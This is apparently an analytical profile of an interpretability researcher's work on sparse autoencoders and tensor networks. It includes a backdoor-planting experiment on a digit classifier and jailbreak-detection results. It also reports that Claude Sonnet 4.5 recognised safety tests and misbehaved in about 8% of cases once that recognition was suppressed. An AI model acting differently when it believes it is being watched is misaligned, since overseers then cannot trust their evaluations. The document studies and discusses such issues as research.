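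He also contributed to *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), about the part of an activation that SAEs fail to reconstruct. In December 2024 he took a break from coding an "edge-sparse" SAE and offered other interpretability researchers at least 20 hours of free calls. An "edge-sparse" SAE is probably one with few connections between features in different layers, a goal stated in the 2023 paper.

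### The dispute over random networks

In January 2025, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) cast doubt on the scores that had supported the 2023 paper. Heap, Lawson and colleagues replaced the weights of Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters with random numbers. Although the resulting networks had learned nothing, in many settings SAEs trained on them scored about as well on automated interpretability as SAEs trained on the original models. Scores fell to near chance only in a control where each token received a new random vector every time it appeared.

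Someone on LessWrong asked how seriously to take the "SAE = dead salmon news". The phrase refers to a brain-scanning study of a dead salmon that cast doubt on much of that field. The asker thought it unlikely that so many talented people had gone astray. Smith replied that "maybe we did go astray", but not for any reason in this paper.

He argued that SAEs on random networks still find single-token features, which respond to one token wherever it occurs. Such features get high scores most easily, because a language model only has to guess the token. He noted that all the examples the researchers printed from random networks were single-token features. Anthropic had trained an SAE on a random one-layer model in 2023 and found single-token features alongside others that nobody could interpret. He also said that a random network would not yield a positional feature like his own.

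The evidence in the paper largely supports the single-token explanation. The printed examples from random networks respond to words or fragments such as "tasks", "Fest" and "Stark". Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each feature's activity was spread across tokens. In random networks, the activity was usually concentrated on one or a few tokens, and descriptions tended to be worse for features with a wider spread. Only trained networks had features that responded to many different tokens and still had accurate descriptions. *Single-Token Features as Extreme Monosemanticity* (2026) adds that, across five trained models, single-token features are concentrated in the first layer.

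Smith's other arguments are weaker. Anthropic's test used a one-layer model, whereas Heap and colleagues found that the gap between trained and random networks narrowed as models grew. He also presented no test of whether a random network could produce a positional feature. A 2024 paper by Adam Karvonen, Smith and others on board-game models offers better support. It found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones, though language models may behave differently.

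His explanation also supports Heap and colleagues' main point that a high average score is not evidence of learned computation. They are right if single-token features can produce such a score, and most of the features in Smith's own July 2023 post stood for single words. Heap and colleagues do not claim that SAEs learn nothing from trained models. Their objection applies to the 2023 paper's comparison with PCA and ICA, which relied on average scores of this kind, but does not affect the causal test, which didn't use them. Smith considered the new study novel and a valid contribution to the field.

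### Feature absorption and the appeal of weights

Smith accepted that SAEs had deeper problems. One is feature absorption, in which a specific feature replaces a general one on some inputs where both should be active. Suppose an SAE has a feature for words beginning with S and another for the word "short". The SAE can lower its penalty on "short" by adding the S direction to the "short" feature and leaving the general feature off. It rebuilds the activation just as well, but the S feature's label is now wrong for "short". If a feature for deception had such gaps, monitoring it would miss some cases of deception.

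In a LessWrong comment, Smith attributed absorption to the pressure to keep few features active, and said he did not know of a measure of what researchers really want. In his reply about random networks, he wrote that he was "really glad" that Apollo Research, the safety organisation where Sharkey had gone to work, had diversified from SAEs into interpreting a network's weights. He thought LessWrong's voters underrated that work by a factor of three.

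### Results since 2025

The most influential criticism came from a Google DeepMind team that had invested heavily in SAEs. In March 2025, Lewis Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported in *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks* that they had tested SAEs for detecting harmful requests, including ones disguised by kinds of jailbreak, or trick prompt, that were absent from the training data. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the activations, detected harmful requests almost perfectly. A detector that used one SAE feature could not fit even the training examples. A detector that used about 20 features could, but it did clearly worse than the probe on the unfamiliar requests. Probes trained on the activations as rebuilt by the SAE also did worse, which suggests that the SAE had discarded relevant information.

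The team stopped prioritising basic SAE research but still found SAEs useful for exploring mysterious behaviour and spotting flaws in datasets. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that simpler methods matched SAEs even at spotting dataset flaws. They described these results in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* as substantially more negative than their earlier ones.

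Other studies have questioned whether SAEs find a model's true features. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2026) reported a case in which SAEs that differed only in their random starting point shared just 30% of their features. Sharkey and his co-authors had assumed in 2022 that separate dictionaries would converge on the right answer. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) returned to artificial data with known features, and three of four modern designs recovered only 7 to 9% of them. On real language models, SAEs with partly random features nearly matched fully trained ones for interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and were level with them at causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). Smith's point about single tokens might explain the interpretability result, but it does not explain the causal editing result.

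Defenders have mostly responded by claiming less for the method. They treat SAEs as a way of grouping activations that gives a rough first picture of a model, and researchers who never expected more have little reason to change their views. The 2023 paper, however, described its method as a step towards "enumerative safety", a complete list of a model's features that could guarantee the absence of dangerous behaviour such as deception. Current SAEs are far from providing such a list.

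The method still helps when researchers do not know in advance what to look for. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (2026) applies SAEs to the human choices used to train chatbots, and finds that a small number of readable features account for most of what can be predicted about those choices. The paper looks for hidden preferences in the data itself, where the commenter on Smith's preference-model study had found the source of the penalty on links.

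## Tensor networks as a more interpretable kind of model, 2025 to 2026

A sparse autoencoder is used to interpret the activations of a network that has already been trained. By late 2025 Smith had decided to change the network itself, to a tensor network, which uses only multiplications and sums, so linear algebra applies to all of it. Others had the idea first. Lee Sharkey, a co-author of the 2023 sparse autoencoder paper, wrote a technical note that year on using layers of this kind for interpretability, and Thomas Dooms, Ward Gauderis and others later developed ways to analyse them. Smith builds on Dooms's work and began by testing whether language models made this way perform well enough to be worth studying.

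### Bilinear layers

A transformer alternates attention layers, which move information between tokens, with MLP layers, which process each token separately. An ordinary MLP takes weighted sums of its input, sets the negative ones to zero (ReLU), and takes weighted sums of the results. A bilinear layer takes two sets of weighted sums of its input and multiplies them in pairs. SwiGLU, which DeepSeek-V3 and other current models use, does the same but first passes one set through a function called swish, which shrinks negative numbers towards zero.

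MLP(x) = D ReLU(Lx)

SwiGLU(x) = D(swish(Lx) ⊙ Rx)

Bilinear(x) = D(Lx ⊙ Rx)

L, R and D are tables of weights, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry.

Suppose x has two entries, L computes x₁ + x₂, R computes x₁ − x₂, and D passes on the product of the two unchanged. The bilinear layer then computes x₁² − x₂² for every input, and a researcher can work this out from the weights without running the layer. The inputs (2, 1) and (−2, −1) both give 3. With the same weights, SwiGLU gives about 2.86 for the first input and 0.14 for the second, and an MLP that uses only x₁ + x₂ gives 3 and 0. To predict the output of SwiGLU or an MLP, the researcher has to know which of these intermediate values are negative, and that depends on the input.

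The weights of a bilinear layer therefore amount to a table with one coefficient for each output and each pair of inputs. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, confirms that this table describes the layer exactly. The survey also covers TensorLens, a method that rewrites an entire ordinary transformer as one tensor. Unlike the bilinear table, this tensor changes with every input, but researchers can use TensorLens on existing models instead of having to train new ones.

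The layer in this example also gives the same output for an input and its negative, which is a weakness. Appending a constant 1 to the input solves this, because multiplying a reading by 1 leaves an ordinary weighted sum in the result.

Stacking bilinear layers creates a bigger problem, because each layer can double the degree of the polynomial. Ten layers can reach degree 1,024, with far too many coefficients to write out. A commenter told Smith that Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had done similar experiments in 2022. Smith replied that Redwood seemed to have split ordinary networks into terms of different degrees, which would fail on tensor networks too because the number of terms grows exponentially. Researchers have to work through the layers one at a time instead.

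In *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, Smith lists as another advantage that making a direction stronger affects the same later components in the same ratios. This is true of a single bilinear layer without a constant, where doubling the input quadruples every output. But a transformer also adds each layer's input to its output. Doubling the input doubles one part of that sum and quadruples the other, so the ratios change in the whole model.

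### Bilinear attention

Ordinary attention scores each pair of tokens by comparing one token's query with the other's key. Softmax then turns each token's scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the token takes in information from the others in those proportions. Softmax uses exponentials and division, which a tensor network can't contain. Smith's replacement trains two sets of queries and keys and multiplies the two scores for each pair of tokens. Scores of 2 and 3 give a weight of 6, while scores of 2 and −1 give −2.

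This makes attention less expressive in two ways. First, the attention weights for a text form a table with a row and a column for each token. With softmax, all the rows can be independent of each other, but with bilinear attention at most d² can be, where d is the size of one attention head. DeepSeek-V3's d of 128 would allow 16,384 independent rows, so this limit matters only in longer texts. Second, bilinear attention can represent only quadratic relationships between tokens in texts of any length, while softmax attention can approximate any continuous relationship.

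In return, bilinear attention can require less computation for long texts. The number of operations grows with n²d for softmax attention, where n is the number of tokens, and with nd³ for bilinear attention if the computer multiplies in the right order. Bilinear attention therefore needs fewer operations when n is greater than d². For a d of 128, Smith mistakenly gives the crossover as 1,600 tokens, but his formula gives 16,384. At a million tokens, softmax attention would need about 61 times as many operations. Smith suspected that the efficient method also uses more memory.

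### The training experiment

Smith trained four language models of about 500 million parameters each on FineWeb, a large collection of web text, one for each combination of SwiGLU or bilinear layers with softmax or bilinear attention. He compared how much training each needed to reach a loss of 3.0, roughly the uncertainty of choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

Replacing SwiGLU with bilinear layers made almost no difference. Replacing softmax attention made the model slightly worse, and the full tensor version needed about 4% more batches of data. His overall estimate for bilinear attention ranges from 15% worse than softmax to 10% better.

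Several things make the 4% uncertain:

- The models with bilinear attention had 10% more parameters. Smith tried to make a fairer comparison with differential attention, a published design that also has extra queries and keys, but it did 100% worse, possibly because of a bug or poor settings.
- Softmax attention ran much faster in practice because it had specialised code for the graphics chips. Smith treated every training step as equally fast.
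- At the size of GPT-2 small, OpenAI's smallest model from 2019, the tensor versions did much worse. Smith thought the likely reason was that other people had tuned the code he used for softmax attention at that size. He did not conclude that tensor models improve faster with scale.
- He also normalised the queries and keys, which a strict tensor network does not allow, so a small part of each model was not a tensor network.

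The result for bilinear layers is more secure than the one for attention. Noam Shazeer had found in 2020 that bilinear layers outperformed an established gated layer at filling in missing text. The attention result comes from one model size and one target loss, and the range of 15% worse to 10% better is Smith's judgment, not a measured margin of error. It is still good evidence against the objection Smith kept hearing, that tensor models are hopelessly inefficient.

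### Comparing two networks by their weights

Smith, Dooms and four students from a mentorship programme then developed tensor similarity, a way to compare two tensor networks without running either. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026) describes the method.

The usual methods are to compare outputs on test data, which misses any behaviour the data do not trigger, and to compare weights directly, which can make identical functions look different. In the example above, exchanging the two readings leaves the output at x₁² − x₂² but changes the list of weights in L, R and D from (1, 1, 1, −1, 1) to (1, −1, 1, 1, 1). The cosine similarity of these lists, which would be 1 if they pointed in the same direction, is only 0.2.

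Tensor similarity compares the tables of coefficients instead. Each coefficient is a sum over the layer's hidden units, the pairs of readings that it multiplies. Reordering the units does not change the sum. Doubling one reading and halving the matching weight in D does not change it either. The method also averages the coefficients of x₁x₂ and x₂x₁, which removes the effect of exchanging the readings. It then calculates:

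similarity(A, B) = E[A(x) · B(x)] / √(E[A(x)²] × E[B(x)²])

A and B are the functions that the two networks compute, and E is the average over inputs whose entries are drawn independently from a standard bell curve. Because the functions are polynomials, these averages can be calculated exactly from the coefficients, without sampling inputs. If A is x₁² − x₂² and B is x₁², the three averages are 2, 4 and 3, so the similarity is 2/√12, or about 0.58. The similarity equals 1 only when one function is a positive multiple of the other.

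For deep networks, the full table is too large to write out, so the algorithm averages the coefficients one layer at a time. Smith calls this method "a very tight approximation" in the LessWrong post that accompanies the paper, but it can fail. Suppose one network squares x₁ and x₂ and then multiplies the results, while another multiplies x₁ by x₂ and then squares the product. Both compute x₁²x₂², yet the layer-by-layer algorithm gives them a similarity of 0. This matters most when comparing networks that may have learned different ways to compute the same answer, and less for snapshots of one network during training, which the main experiments compared.

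#### Backdoors and forgetting

In the first of these experiments, the researchers planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a particular trigger sets off. They trained a network with one bilinear layer to recognise digits in photographs of house numbers. They then added a small black diamond to 10% of the images, labelled those images 9, and continued training. The network classified 96% of images with the diamond as 9, while its accuracy on clean test images stayed at 81%.

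The table shows how sharply each method separated the snapshots from before and after the backdoor. The score is the average similarity within the two groups minus the average similarity between them.

| Method | Separation |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
| Weights compared directly | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity for the digit 9 only | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the diamond | 0.62 |

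Comparing outputs works best, but only for someone who already knows the trigger. Smith acknowledged that looking only at the digit 9 would also be cheating, though he expected tracing the change through the weights to point mostly to that digit. The test also requires a snapshot from before the attack, which the buyer of a finished model may not have. Further training on harmless data also changes a network, so a low similarity is evidence of a change but not of danger.

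In another experiment, the team trained a network on the digits 0 to 4, added the other digits one at a time, removed the 9 and then restored it. Tensor similarity grouped the version that had forgotten the 9 with earlier versions that had never seen it. The coefficients for the digit 9 showed this pattern most clearly, so the method could identify which digit the network had forgotten. Comparing the weights directly did not show the expected pattern.

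#### Arithmetic and language

The third network learned to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113. Networks often memorise the training examples for this task and only later learn a general method that uses waves of particular frequencies. This network's accuracy on new examples jumped to 100%, but tensor similarity showed that the network kept reorganising long afterwards, as its frequencies settled. Earlier researchers had worked out the general method, so the team could check tensor similarity against a known answer.

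No such answer existed for the last model, a two-layer transformer language model with about 2.9 million parameters and no MLPs. Across 101 snapshots, the other measures separated only the earliest from the rest, while tensor similarity showed several distinct stages. The team did not investigate what changed between these stages, so the experiment does not show that the differences matter.

#### The objection about random strings

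A commenter on the post pointed out that the measure does not favour realistic inputs, so much of the difference between two language models could come from their behaviour on random strings that nobody would type. Smith replied that this was "actually a feature (not a bug)" for him, and that researchers could adapt the formula to the statistics of a particular dataset.

His reply is convincing for backdoors, since an attacker may deliberately choose a meaningless trigger that nobody would type by accident. It is less convincing for judging whether two models behave alike in normal use. Adapting the formula to a dataset also brings back some of the dependence on data that the method was supposed to avoid.

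Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues used a toy task with nine kinds of data to test how much the choice of inputs matters. The correlation between tensor similarity and the similarity of the actual outputs was above 0.9 for eight of them, but fell to 0.61 for the ninth, where one input was always −10. In that case the networks learned never to choose that input, so many of their weights had no effect on the answer, but tensor similarity still included those weights. Language models also receive only a small part of the possible inputs, so the commenter's worry is realistic.

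### Interpretable models for high-stakes work

In May 2026 Smith expanded his argument for small, reliable models. He proposed using general-purpose black-box models for low-stakes work and narrow, interpretable models in banks, power grids and medicine. He thought completely interpretable models would support a multi-billion-dollar industry even if they were ten times less efficient. Medical-imaging networks have only about 10 to 150 million parameters, so the extra cost could be modest. A hospital supplier could easily afford even ten times the $500 he spent on his language-model experiments.

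He also expected that a safer option, once it existed, would create demand and give regulators something to require. He gave two precedents. In 1987 the American College of Radiology offered voluntary accreditation for mammogram quality. Only half of facilities applied, and half of those passed. In 1992 Congress made accreditation compulsory. In 1982 seven people died after taking Tylenol laced with cyanide, and within two months the Food and Drug Administration required tamper-evident packaging. Smith argued that regulators could act so fast because manufacturers already knew how to make such packaging.

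The mammography case supports the idea that a voluntary standard can become law, but it counts against the idea that a better option creates its own demand, because by Smith's figures only about a quarter of facilities had earned accreditation before Congress acted. Radiologists could also agree on what a good image looked like, but there is no agreed test for whether a model is completely interpretable. Tamper-evident packaging was cheap and left the medicine unchanged, while an interpretable model might cost more or perform worse.

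Buyers can also judge a black box by its record in trials. Smith noted that AI products in radiology currently rely on maps that highlight parts of an image after the model has made its decision, so hospitals already buy systems they cannot fully explain. Interpretable models would have to offer something that trials do not. Smith's best candidate is reliability when conditions change, such as when a hospital uses a model trained on another hospital's patients. If researchers could demonstrate this reliability, the precedents would become much more relevant.

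### What Smith cannot yet interpret

Smith gave tensor networks a 40% chance of solving the full problem of interpretability, and was extremely pessimistic about other approaches progressing fast enough. He did not explain how he reached the 40% estimate. He admitted that he could not yet interpret even a tensor transformer the size of GPT-2 small, so he had no safe alternative to offer.

He called the bottleneck "deconfusion, NOT capabilities". Tensor networks let researchers calculate almost anything they can define, but nobody has good definitions of a feature, a circuit or simplicity, so he did not rank training larger models among his ten most useful projects. He estimated that four or five people were working on the approach full-time, and would assign a few to scaling only if there were a hundred people.

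His attempts to split a tensor into meaningful parts have run into two problems. Dooms found a standard way to rewrite a multi-layer tensor network with fewer parts, but nearly every part then connects to every part in the next layer, which makes parts in later layers hard to explain. The method also requires the parts to be at right angles to each other, which is a serious restriction because features in superposition cannot all be at right angles.

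In 2026 Smith responded by returning to problems with known answers. In a proposal for a mentorship programme, he described an artificial language whose rules he had chosen. In it, for example, the word "alice" precedes "sees" 70% of the time, "helps" 20% and "finds" 10%. He trained a two-layer tensor transformer on this language and could read such probabilities from its weights. Four other rules linked words that were further apart. He found two of these where he expected them, and the other two as pairs of negative numbers whose product was positive. Sharkey and his co-authors had also used artificial data in 2022 so that they would know the right answers.

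### Ambitious and pragmatic interpretability

Smith aims for ambitious interpretability, whereas pragmatic researchers settle for partial insight that is useful in practice. Neel Nanda, who leads the Google DeepMind team that lost confidence in sparse autoencoders, once shared Smith's aim. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for the *80,000 Hours* podcast, summarised Nanda's newer view by saying that the most ambitious vision of the field is "probably dead".

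Nanda argued in 2025 that without a major breakthrough, neither interpretability nor tests of a model's behaviour would provide highly reliable protection against superintelligent AI. He took "highly reliable" to mean something like a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe. Researchers may find a circuit for deception, but if they don't, they cannot tell whether they missed one. Models also seem to contain a long tail of messy rules alongside their cleaner structure. He still wanted to use interpretability as one imperfect defence alongside others, such as reading a model's written reasoning.

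His team described its change of course that December in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The paper's main example came from Anthropic, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misaligned behaviour in the company's tests, partly because it recognised them as tests. When researchers altered its activations to weaken that recognition, it misbehaved about 8% of the time. The researchers had found a flaw in the safety tests of a leading model without understanding most of how the model worked. Smith's approach has produced nothing of comparable practical use.

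The team also saw no sign that inherently interpretable models would become efficient enough for leading AI systems. Smith's training experiment partly answers this, because it suggests that the tensor architecture itself reduces efficiency only slightly. But he expects the further constraints needed to make such a model understandable to reduce it more. Tensor similarity also only partly addresses Nanda's worry about proving that something is absent. It can compare two networks over all inputs, but nobody can supply a second network that represents the absence of deception.

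Their goals also differ. Nanda is mainly concerned with powerful general systems, whereas Smith's plan could succeed in hospitals and banks while companies keep building general black boxes. The plan would reduce the danger from those systems only if investment moved away from them or governments restricted them.

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Leo Gao of OpenAI, argues more broadly for Smith's side. Gao argues that a safety method is more likely to keep working on future models if researchers understand why it works. He accepts that existing techniques all score zero on the strictest tests of understanding, but thinks steady progress is possible on weaker ones. One critic replied that no person could hold all the detail an AI system absorbs from the world, and that a more modest version of the goal would hardly differ from the pragmatic approach.

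Smith's pessimism about other methods is hard to justify from the evidence so far. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao also trains new models to be easier to understand, but does it by setting most of their weights to zero. In 2022, researchers needed more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, to explain how a model picks the right name in a sentence. Gao's group can explain behaviour of roughly similar complexity with about six channels and neurons.

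In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire goes further and questions whether special architectures are necessary. He argues that researchers misread the evidence for superposition. In the last layer of an early image model, almost no neurons made sense, but after ordinary improvements to the architecture, 99 to 100% of them were easy to interpret. He presents this as a working hypothesis, and even if individual neurons are readable, researchers would still have to explain how the neurons work together. But if he is right, researchers could study the models that companies already use, and the main advantage of tensor networks would be that their calculations are exact.
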